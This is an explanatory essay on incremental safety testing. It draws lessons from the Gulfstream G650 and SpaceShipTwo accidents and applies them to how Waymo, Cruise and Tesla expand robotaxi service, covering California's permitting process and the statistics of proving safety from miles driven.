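A safety review board decides whether a new block of tests may begin. Gulfstream's board for its G650 take-off and landing tests met in October 2010, with about 30 managers, engineers and pilots present. But a board that meets only at the start cannot consider what the team learns from the flights. The NTSB argues for control gates, points at which a technical manager confirms that the earlier work is complete before the next phase starts.

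Changing the aircraft can also invalidate earlier test results. On 3 March 2011 a G650 drifted to the right during its take-off run, and the pilot could not correct it with the rudder. Engineers traced the problem to a change in the flight control software that had affected the yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side. After a change like this, a careful team repeats the affected tests, starting well inside the old limits. For the same reason, the Air Force standard requires a backup test aircraft built late enough in production to have the final configuration.

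### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 crashed during a take-off test at Roswell, New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two engineers aboard. Gulfstream had already written a hazard analysis for the tests, convened a review board and set a limit on how far the nose could rise.

The company had guaranteed that the jet could take off within 6,000 feet, give or take 8 percent. To show this, pilots reduced one engine to idle during the take-off run and continued into the air. The aircraft had to pass a height of 35 feet at a target speed, V2. It was consistently going faster, which meant it had used too much runway. The team tried to fix this by changing how the pilot raised the nose.

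There had been warning signs on two earlier flights. On 16 November 2010, in a related test of the lowest speed at which the G650 could lift off, the pilot raised the nose 3 degrees further than planned, and the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off. The other pilot pushed the control column forward and recovered, and the crew immediately repeated the test successfully. The team concluded that the pilot had over-rotated, and decided that in future pilots must have recent experience of the manoeuvre or build up to it.

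That was true, but it did not explain why the aircraft had rolled. On 14 March 2011 another G650 take-off ended the same way, with an 8-degree roll to the right. While still in the cockpit, the two pilots attributed it to a stall. Afterwards one of them, a senior test pilot, discussed the data with the lead flight test engineer, who was also worried about a stall. The angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the oncoming air, had reached 11.5 degrees. They did not expect a stall below 13 degrees, so they decided that the wing had not stalled.

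In doing so, they used a prediction to dismiss the evidence against it. They blamed sideslip instead, meaning the aircraft had been flying slightly sideways, and thought the lack of a working yaw damper had made it worse. The unexpected result led the team to stop one-engine take-off tests for 19 days, until Gulfstream had fixed the damper, but they restarted still believing the wrong explanation.

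| Date | Predicted stall angle | Actual stall angle | Explanation before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° | Pilot raised the nose too far |
| 14 March 2011 | 13° or more | 11.0° | Sideslip, with the yaw damper off |
| 2 April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° | – |

The prediction was wrong because it underestimated how much the ground lowers the stall angle. When an aircraft flies within about one wingspan of the runway, the ground alters the airflow and the wing stalls at a smaller angle. To account for this, Gulfstream had at first subtracted 2 degrees from the stall angle it had measured at altitude. In March the lead engineer misinterpreted flight data and reduced the correction to 1.6 degrees. Calculations after the crash showed that it should have been as much as 3.25 degrees.

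The stall warning depended on the same mistaken assumption. Gulfstream had set the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, to operate at 85 percent of the usable range of angle of attack. When warnings began to interrupt the take-off tests, engineers raised the setting to 90 percent. They believed this reduced the margin before the stall from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. On the day of the crash, however, the wing stalled at 11.2 degrees, before the angle of attack reached either the 85 percent setting (11.6 degrees) or the 90 percent setting (12.3 degrees).

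The team could have discovered this from data it already had. After the crash, engineers used a simulator to calculate the forces that should have acted on the aircraft, then compared them with the forces needed to produce its recorded motion. The difference included a large force rolling the aircraft to the right, a sign that the airflow had separated from the right wing. The same analysis of the two earlier flights showed that the wing had stalled then too.

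Gulfstream had set V2 at the lowest value the rules allowed and worked backwards from it to the earlier speeds in the take-off. The lift-off tests of November 2010 provided another check on these targets, because their data could have shown that the speeds were too low. But no control gate required those results before new tests began. The lead engineer, who had to plan, run and write up the tests, finished his draft report only about a week before the crash, and the group that calculated the speeds did not review it until a month afterwards.

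A change intended partly as a precaution then made the target speeds even harder to meet. Six days before the crash, the lead engineer and a performance specialist agreed to lower the initial nose-up target for some take-offs from 10 degrees to 9, which would help keep the aircraft below the angles at which it had rolled. The wing produces less lift at 9 degrees, so the aircraft needed about 4 knots more to leave the ground, but nobody raised the target speeds to match.

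On the morning of 2 April, the crew completed 11 take-offs and exceeded the target speed on every one, by 4 to 12 knots. In response, they paused for less and less time at 9 degrees before raising the nose further. The day before, the lead engineer had told the team to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees in the initial part. But he had not said how long this limit applied, although the aircraft would have to exceed 11 degrees at some point in the climb. The limit was also not on the test cards, and no one in the ground trailer had the job of monitoring it.

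On the tenth take-off, the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after lift-off. An engineer in the trailer remarked that the angle was a little high, the pilot explained why, and the tests continued. On the twelfth take-off, the right wing stalled as the aircraft left the ground. The stick shaker activated only after the stall, and it stopped when the pilot lowered the nose, even though the wing was still stalled. The wingtip dragged along the runway, and the aircraft slid off the runway, hit a concrete structure and caught fire.

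The NTSB gives several reasons why testing continued after the earlier rolls. Gulfstream had no adequate process for a senior engineering review of unexpected results, and the safety review board did not meet again. The head of the G650 programme did not hear about either roll before the crash. The company had also publicly committed to certification by the third quarter of 2011. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed, though it conceded that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. The NTSB concluded that the pressure was real and that the company's procedures were too weak to counter it.

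Gulfstream had investigated similar rolls much more thoroughly on two earlier jets. In one case the wingtip struck the runway, and in the other the aircraft landed hard. The G650 rolls did no damage, which probably made them easier to explain away. Gulfstream's chief test pilot suggested that the FAA's involvement in the earlier flights might also have made a difference. The FAA supervises certification flights but has no formal authority over a manufacturer's own development tests.

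Gulfstream suspended take-off and landing performance tests until December 2011, then repeated the company tests successfully. The new V2 for the accident flight's conditions was 150 knots, up from 135. The company also ran simulations at the test site during the flights, and committed to stop testing if the aircraft performed differently from the simulations and nobody could explain why.

### SpaceShipTwo

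The G650 team saw the warning signs and misread them, but in the second accident, SpaceShipTwo's, the dangerous event had never occurred in the earlier flights. SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic's space tourism business. A carrier aircraft released it at high altitude, and it fired its rocket to climb. For the return, it swung its twin tail booms up 60 degrees to create drag and stay stable, using a system the company called the feather. Locks held the tail in its normal position, and separate actuators raised and lowered it.

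The flight on 31 October 2014 was the fourth under rocket power, and it was a large step that changed several things at once. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), the first three burns lasted 16, 20 and 20 seconds, and the fourth was to last 38. The motor also had a new nylon fuel that produced more thrust, and the crew intended to re-enter with the feather raised at Mach 1.2. But the vehicle broke up less than 11 seconds after ignition, sooner than any of the earlier burns had ended.

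The copilot was supposed to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4, but he unlocked it at about Mach 0.8. At that speed the air pushed the tail upwards, and the actuators were not strong enough to hold it down without the locks. The tail swung up and the vehicle broke apart. The copilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

The procedure called for unlocking the feather during the climb so that the crew would discover a jammed lock before Mach 1.8, while they could still shut down the motor and return safely without the feather. The cockpit display therefore showed a caution if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5. Unlocking during the climb also made it possible to unlock too early, but Air & Space's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error* reports that the developers had concentrated on the danger of unlocking too late, and that no warning system guarded against unlocking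 too early.

Scaled's hazard analysis listed an uncommanded movement of the feather during the climb as catastrophic. Engineers then drew a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could cause it. They assumed that the crew would release the locks at the right time, so the tail could move only if both the left and right actuator systems failed. They put the chance of this below one in a million and concluded that the design needed no further protection. But their estimate left out the possibility that the crew would release the locks at the wrong time, which could let the tail move without any equipment failure.

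Earlier flights had shown that air loads on the tail could overpower its actuators. On the second powered flight, the crew deliberately flew near the edge of the conditions allowed with the feather unlocked, and the feather moved by about 0.8 degrees for less than a second. This was partly because, after a short burn, SpaceShipTwo slowed through the speed of sound at a lower altitude than it would on a full mission, in denser air that pushed harder on the tail. The shorter burn was a smaller step in speed and altitude, but it increased this load.

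The team had much less evidence about the copilot's timing. Crews had unlocked the feather on only two powered flights, at Mach 1.31 instead of the planned 1.2 and at Mach 1.36 instead of 1.3. Both times they unlocked it late, which was safer than unlocking it early. Before the fourth flight the copilot completed 112 simulator runs, with no reports that he had ever unlocked early. But the simulator did not reproduce the vibration and acceleration of a rocket flight, which he had last experienced 18 months before, and it did not show the feather opening if unlocked too soon. His clean simulator record was therefore weak evidence of what he would do in flight, working from memory with only seconds for each task.

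Further reviews by Scaled and the FAA did not fix the problem. Scaled held three flight readiness reviews in October 2014, and participants told the NTSB that they had not discussed the feather system. The FAA had recognised in 2013 that Scaled's hazard analysis did not meet the agency's requirements on human error. It issued a waiver, which Scaled had not requested, without checking that the company's other precautions would work.

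Increasing burn time in smaller steps would not have prevented this accident. The chance of an early unlock did not depend on how long the motor was due to burn, and every flight passed through the dangerous speeds within seconds of ignition. Build-up can reveal a hazard that grows from step to step if engineers measure it, as they do with damping or wing loads. An error that a trained pilot might make once in a hundred flights shows no such trend, and a handful of successful flights is little evidence of how likely it is.

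A design that made the error impossible would have been better protection. Safety engineers generally prefer design changes to warnings, and warnings to training, but Scaled had relied on training alone. After the accident, Virgin designed an automatic mechanism to stop a pilot from unlocking the feather at the wrong time (collectSPACE, 2015).

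## How a robotaxi service area grows

Waymo goes through much the same stages in each new American city. People drive the cars first, to build a detailed map. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist at the wheel, and after that with an empty driver's seat and employees as passengers. Waymo then opens rides to members of the public from a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app. Unlike a flight-test crew, Waymo keeps the conditions roughly the same from stage to stage, and changes who can catch a mistake and how many people it could hurt.

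### From the first map to open doors

Waymo will probably follow a similar order abroad. It plans to reach Madrid in 2027, and El Español expects human drivers to map the streets and specialists to test the cars before any commercial service begins (*Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Waymo told the CPUC that before its cars drive in a new area, a team also studies local traffic laws and driving habits and updates the software to suit them.

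While specialists are at the wheel, Waymo compares the system's driving with what it calls a "proven baseline" and looks for anything specific to the city. Engineers adjust the software as needed, check the changes on the road and in simulation, and include them in the regular updates. Waymo described this method in *Safe, Routine, Ready* when it announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in late 2025. It did not specify the baseline or how large a shortfall would delay a city's driverless launch.

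The specialists make this stage safer, but they also remove some of the evidence of how the cars drive unaided. They may take over at any time and, according to Waymo's filing, are more likely to do so in unusual traffic. The cars therefore complete many ordinary miles unaided but fewer in unusual traffic. Engineers can simulate what a car would have done if the specialist had not taken over, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator models other road users.

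Removing the specialist is the largest step, because afterwards nobody in the car can correct its driving. Waymo says that it holds a formal safety review before deployment and that a published paper sets out the acceptance criteria. Its announcements for individual cities don't include a pass mark, the number of specialist miles or takeovers, or any test results. Investigators of the Gulfstream crash could compare the predicted stall angles with the real ones, but outsiders would need Waymo's records to make a similar comparison for Denver or Tampa.

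The employee stage has been short in the newest cities. On 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would soon begin driverless rides for employees in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. It admitted the first public riders in three of those cities on 1 September, so the employee-only stage there lasted less than eight weeks.

Waymo starts service in a new city with a small group of riders from a waiting list and admits more before opening to everyone. When it launched in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, only a limited number of app users could book, WLRN reported in *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people from the Dallas list by 4 August, when it let anyone there hail a car. It opened Houston to everyone on 20 August, after carrying more than 100,000 from the list. In Nashville, this stage lasted under three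 months, from April to 25 June. Waymo does not say what it looks for during this stage, but customers presumably run into problems that employees don't, such as awkward pick-up points and not knowing how the service works.

Some steps start again when something else changes, such as the type of route or the vehicle model. In August Waymo was still testing at Dallas's Love Field airport, and it planned driverless tests on the city's freeways as the last step before offering those routes to the public. It had also gone back to testing with a specialist aboard for a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. This resembles the flight-test rule that a changed aircraft must repeat the affected tests.

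### From one area to fifteen

Waymo's first driverless tests in California, in 2018, covered parts of five neighbouring Silicon Valley towns. Automotive Fleet quoted the company's plan to enlarge that area as it gained "confidence and experience". Waymo's first public rides were in Phoenix, in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

Waymo does not regularly publish data on its service areas and rides, so the table below combines scattered figures. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

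| Date | US metropolitan areas | Service area, square miles | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Part of the Phoenix suburbs | – |
| May 2024 | A few | – | About 50,000 |
| Spring 2025 | – | – | Over 230,000 |
| November 2025 | 5 | San Francisco Peninsula 260 | – |
| January–February 2026 | 6, then 10 | – | Over 450,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | Nashville opens with 60 | – |
| 1 September 2026 | 14 | About 1,500 across 12 areas; San Diego opens with 50 | – |
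| Early November 2026 | 15 | Nearly 250 more; Bay Area now 350 | Over 500,000 |

The Peninsula figure comes from ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix*, and the later Bay Area figure from KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay*. UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas* gives the opening sizes of Nashville and San Diego. The September total is the sum of minimum figures that Bloomberg compiled and Herger (2026) relayed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. It is rough, since Bloomberg put Los Angeles at a little over 120 square miles, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* described a 210-square-mile region in November.

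Even so, the steps have become larger. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that Waymo would enlarge five service areas within about a week. The nearly 250 square miles added is almost as much as its whole Peninsula network covered a year earlier, and about a sixth of the September total. Each addition borders streets that Waymo already serves, so it is a gentler step than a new city of the same size.

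The table's weekly ride figures are less certain than they look. For spring 2025, the table converts the monthly total of over a million rides in Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). The May 2024 figure comes from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In December 2026, that article still quoted "more than 500,000", a number Waymo had announced earlier in the year. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from CPUC data that California alone had about 357,000 rides a week in September. The national figure was probably well above half a million by then, but no public source confirms that Waymo was near its target of a million a week by the end of 2026. Ride counts also understate how much the cars drive, since nearly half of their miles in California are driven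 without a passenger.

Press reports disagree about the number of cities too. On 1 September Waymo counted 14, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13. Waymo's figure matches the ten areas WLRN named in February plus Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The fifteenth is almost certainly Las Vegas, where Waymo was signing up interested riders in August. El Español's figure of five cities, used in October, refers to the places in Waymo's safety statistics. Some writers also count San Francisco and San José as two cities, though Waymo runs them as one service area.

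A city can be on the list while its service is paused. Waymo stopped running in San Antonio for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads, and had only recently returned by November, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. The September count of 14 is correct only if it includes San Antonio, where the public probably could not get a ride at the time.

### Who sets the boundary in California

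In California, Waymo proposes its own operating limits by describing the operational design domain in its permit application to the DMV. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. Waymo must apply again before it adds territory.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then requires a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach the company during a trip, and what happens if someone outside the car threatens them. The commission itself decided Waymo's first application for paid driverless rides, but its staff handle later changes and check only whether the new plan meets existing rules. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates.

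| Territory | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Much more of northern and southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

(Waymo's own filing dates the third CPUC approval to 1 May 2025.)

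Waymo took two months of the last gap to file its plan with the CPUC. In May, CPUC staff asked for more detail on how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and looked after riders during major disruptions. The CPUC did not review the quality of the driving, which was the DMV's responsibility. The DMV had decided the previous November that the cars could drive safely in San Diego.

San Diego's public transport agency told the CPUC it feared that stalled cars would block streets and trolley tracks, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in where the cars operate. The CPUC staff replied that road safety belonged to the DMV and local control to a separate rulemaking. Waymo argues that a local veto would create a patchwork of rules, which is a fair concern for a service that crosses city limits all day, but the transport agency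 had no way to influence this decision.

Local officials can change the boundary only in an emergency. Under the April 2026 rules, which the state is phasing in, they can close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV. The same rules let the DMV limit where, how fast or in what weather a company's cars can drive, and how many it can run.

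New entrants must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to carry the public. They must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicles and how the company runs them are safe. A large operator can easily meet the mileage requirement. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers 50,000 in about two hours. The requirement is still difficult for everyone else. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and six have permits to test without one.

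Waymo, rather than any of these bodies, chose to start public freeway rides in November 2025. It could set the timing because the domain that the DMV had approved in March already covered every road type and speed limit.

Robotaxi territory also grows in steps. An approval in August 2026 covered 18 counties and allowed Waymo to more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that growth would be gradual (*Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, 2026). San Diego was next, while Sacramento still needed validation.

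Such a broad permit has some merit. Waymo knows far more than the DMV about how its software handles a particular junction, and a regulator that had to approve every street would probably end up copying the company's assessment. The drawback is that the order and size of the steps depend on Waymo's judgement, and outsiders cannot see the measurements behind them.

### Is the system "highly transferable"?

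Waymo told the CPUC that its technology had proved "highly transferable to new environments". It wrote in *Safe, Routine, Ready* that it was finding fewer local peculiarities with each new city. If so, experience in Phoenix is good evidence of how its cars will perform in Nashville, and a new city needs a check more than a full test programme.

The speed of the recent openings fits the claim, although it could equally reflect confidence or commercial pressure. Atlanta is better evidence, because when Waymo added it to its safety analysis in June 2026, the cars' advantage over human drivers on injury crashes was about as large there as elsewhere. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, said in the same post that the consistency across places strengthened the conclusions. I give this some weight, since the five cities in the analysis have different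 road layouts and traffic. But the analysis leaves out the ten newest of the fifteen areas.

Crash rates are also a poor measure of rare mistakes that usually harm nobody. Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In this kind of recall, the company updates the robotaxis' software, and the cars don't need to go to a garage.

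Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. The Austin school district had reported 19 incidents by late November, five of them after Waymo updated the software to deal with the problem. A child who steps out from behind a stopped bus expects the traffic to have stopped too, so passing the bus is dangerous even if the cars have not yet hit anyone.

School buses show a weakness in how Waymo checks a new city. Comparing the driving with a baseline from other cities reveals where the system does worse than usual, but not faults that the baseline already contains. Drivers across the United States have to stop for school buses, and if Waymo's cars mishandle them everywhere, the comparison will not flag the problem in Austin.

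Such a fault can also go unnoticed because of the time of year. In San Diego, Denver and Tampa, employees took driverless rides between early July and the end of August, largely during the school holidays. Specialists may have encountered plenty of school buses earlier in the year, but the employee rides, the last test before the service opened to the public, would have encountered few.

Other software faults have appeared in more than one place. The construction-zone failures of spring 2026 occurred in both Arizona and California. In November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Flooded streets, a partly local problem, led Waymo to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May.

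Ordinary driving seems to transfer well from one city to another, but the claim is much weaker for rare situations. Sharing one driving system across cities is also a reason to be cautious about expanding quickly, because each new city exposes more people to any faults that remain, although it also means that a good correction reaches every city at once.

Each time before removing the specialist, testers could stage a stopped school bus, a police officer waving cars through and a coned-off lane. Waiting for ordinary traffic to produce these situations is rather like relying on natural turbulence to shake a wing. Waymo runs closed-course trials as part of its expansion process (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but its city announcements do not list the scenarios.

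### Cruise

In June 2022 the CPUC allowed Cruise, which General Motors owned, to charge for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am, when there is less traffic. On 10 August 2023, the same day it approved Waymo's service, the commission let Cruise charge for rides across the city at all hours.

Less than eleven weeks later, on 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for driverless testing. On 2 October, a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information about its technology.

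The same accident could have happened at 11 pm under the old permit, so it does not by itself show that Cruise extended its hours too quickly. Pulling over is normally the safe response, but here the car pulled over without recognising that someone was underneath. As with SpaceShipTwo, months of successful trips had provided almost no evidence about a combination of events that had not yet occurred. According to the California State Assembly document, Cruise lost both permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

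### Tesla

Tesla let the public ride much earlier in the process. It opened a small service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and enlarged the area while the monitors were still aboard. In its recent cities, Waymo has removed the specialist before carrying customers. A monitor can protect early passengers, but removing the monitor later is a large step in a service that already has regular users.

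In January 2026 Tesla began running cars in Austin with no monitor. The change seems to have been gradual, because *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) found signs only in August that the whole fleet there was unsupervised. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that, by Tesla's own count, its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September. On those figures, they covered more unsupervised miles in about six weeks than in the previous six months.

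Tesla has also added cities. Dallas had unsupervised cars from April, and Orlando and Tampa opened in late July. Fort Worth followed on 2 November with no monitors from its first public day, becoming the seventh city with such a service, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). San Antonio opened later that month, but Tesla did not specify whether monitors would be aboard. Tesla no longer seems to think each city needs a public period with monitors. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, as saying there was "no fundamental reason" to stay in Austin, a claim about transfer much like Waymo's.

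These services are small in all but a few cities. UA.News reports more than 400 registered vehicles in Austin but 24 in Fort Worth and five in Miami. A tiny fleet limits the harm a bad decision can do, but it also produces evidence slowly. Five cars each driving 150 miles a day would take more than two months to cover 50,000 miles.

Tesla has overtaken Waymo in registered automated vehicles in Texas, with 1,507 on 17 November against Waymo's 1,321. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Tesla's network covered fewer miles with paying passengers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, so its growth has been uneven.

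About half of those registered cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla introduced them to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. NHTSA opened an investigation one day after the Austin launch (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The design also makes it harder to go back to having a human behind the wheel. When Waymo lost confidence in its freeway driving, it could put specialists back in the driver's seat and continue testing. Tesla can do that with a Model Y, but it would have to add controls to a Cybercab.

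Kothari writes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla chose Texas and Florida partly because they have fewer regulatory obstacles. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla has no permit for driverless passenger service, people still drive or supervise its cars.

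## What miles driven can show about the next step

California's requirement of 50,000 driverless test miles would reveal a car that crashes every few thousand miles, but it could easily miss one that is much worse than a human driver. On its crash-data page, Waymo estimates that people driving in five of its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver has an 83 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A system with five times that injury-crash rate would still have a 39 percent chance.

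### The rule of three

Suppose crashes of one kind happen independently of each other, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A fleet that averages r crashes per mile has a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without a crash when rn equals ln 20, which is very nearly 3. If the rate is higher than 3/n, the chance is less than 5 percent. A company with no crashes in n miles can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that its crash rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound is 60 crashes per million miles, 16 times the human rate for injury crashes.

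Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles, because a worse human record is easier to beat.

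If one death occurs, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate accurately takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. To know the rate to within 20 percent, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a company can check for them sooner. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's estimates of human crash rates and, in the last row, to the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

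| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. But Waymo's main crash tables combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a separate comparison for deaths.

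The rule of three also treats every mile as a repeat of the same experiment, with the same software on the same kind of road. When Waymo changes either, its old miles become weaker evidence. For a new kind of road or weather, Waymo starts with no directly relevant driverless miles.

### What Waymo can test before it has the miles

Waymo faced this problem in its first driverless service. By September 2020, the company had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). Even with no serious-injury crashes in those 74,000 miles, Waymo could not have ruled out a rate of about 40 per million miles, nearly 200 times the human rate in the table above.

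The company therefore had to predict how safe its cars would be. Webb, Smith and colleagues describe tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Each can find faults that the others miss. Statistics from driverless service later provide a check on the prediction.

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in thousands of rare or dangerous situations; faults introduced by new software | Anything the simulator models badly, such as how people react to the car |
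| Closed course | Whether the real car brakes, steers and senses as expected; mistakes in staged hazards | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
| Public roads with a specialist aboard | Unfamiliar situations and faults in everyday driving | Most rare events; what the car would have done if the specialist had not taken over |
| Driverless miles compared with human crash rates | How often crashes really happen, including from causes nobody predicted | Dangerous mistakes that happen not to cause a crash; the effect of a recent change |

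Waymo combines the first three in what it calls simulated deployments, which estimate how a version of the software would perform if it drove alone in a particular area. In one method, engineers run the software against recordings of past drives. This covers many miles quickly, but the whole drive is simulated. In the other, the software drives a real car with a specialist aboard, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the specialist had not taken over. This method is slower but more credible, because most of the driving is real.

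Both methods also have to model the other drivers. Engineers can check the simulated car on a closed course, for example by braking hard and comparing the real stopping distance with the simulated one, much as aircraft engineers use a ground vibration test to correct a flutter model. Engineers have no equally direct way to check the simulated behavior of other drivers.

Waymo also tests how well its cars avoid collisions in emergencies that other road users cause. It compares them with a model of a sober, attentive driver, which is a higher standard than crash statistics because those include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A self-driving car avoids such lapses by design, but Webb, Smith and colleagues say that this alone does not make it safe enough.

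### How Waymo approves a release

In 2020 Waymo said it made its decision by combining an ordered review of all this evidence with engineering judgement. It required a review for new software, a major hardware change, the removal of the specialist, or any significant expansion of the operational design domain. After approval, the new operation was to start small and grow if the cars performed as expected, which Waymo called "purposeful gradualism".

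Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, turned this into a plan for a safety case. The goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's usual definition of safety, which accepts that some risk will remain. They describe Waymo's approval as a prediction of how the cars will perform, which the company must then check against results on the road. They warn that reaching high confidence from crash statistics alone will take years.

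Waymo published its list of approval criteria two years later. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve. Six concern how the car drives:

- how well it avoids collisions that others start
- its predicted crash rate at each level of severity
- how often it stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic
- whether it obeys traffic laws
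- how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- how it handles situations likely to cause severe injury

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checking the system against its written requirements, tracing the causes of software bugs, managing known risks, and monitoring the cars in service. Some depend on whether staff have finished the work and how thoroughly they did it. A company with an excellent crash prediction could therefore still not be ready, for example if it had not finished its hazard analysis.

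The predicted crash rate combines real collisions, simulated ones and near misses. Near misses are more common than crashes, so engineers can see a change in fewer miles. Of the three, near misses are the most like the falling damping that warns a flight-test crew of flutter, though engineers may learn nothing about the next kind of traffic from a near miss in the current one.

Each criterion has a named owner, who proposes a target and reports on the results. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board, made up of company executives, approves the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody should be able to choose a target after seeing the results.

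The board also decides how to release the software. It can leave a new condition, such as denser fog, out of the approved domain. It can send the software to part of the fleet first, limit the total miles, and set a lower limit in a city where the evidence is weaker. The rule of three shows why a mileage limit helps. Suppose a fleet has driven 5 million miles in a new condition without a serious-injury crash. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of serious-injury crashes would be 0.6 over another 1 million miles and 12 over another 20 million.

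These sensible controls address a weakness that helped cause the Gulfstream crash, where the safety review board did not meet again after the unexpected rolls. But Waymo's paper, like its city announcements, gives no thresholds for passing. NASA's engineers, by contrast, published the damping ratio that the X-56A had to exceed before it could fly faster.

Failing one criterion does not automatically block a deployment at Waymo either. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failed indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked a deployment or led Waymo to restrict one. Combining the evidence by judgement is reasonable when the criteria measure such different things. But it lets good results overall outweigh one worrying result more easily, and the people judging work for the company that wants to expand. Waymo has staff outside the approval process who write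 and challenge the safety case, but they are employees too. Waymo (2025) acknowledged in its public summary of the criteria that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

### Waymo's crash record

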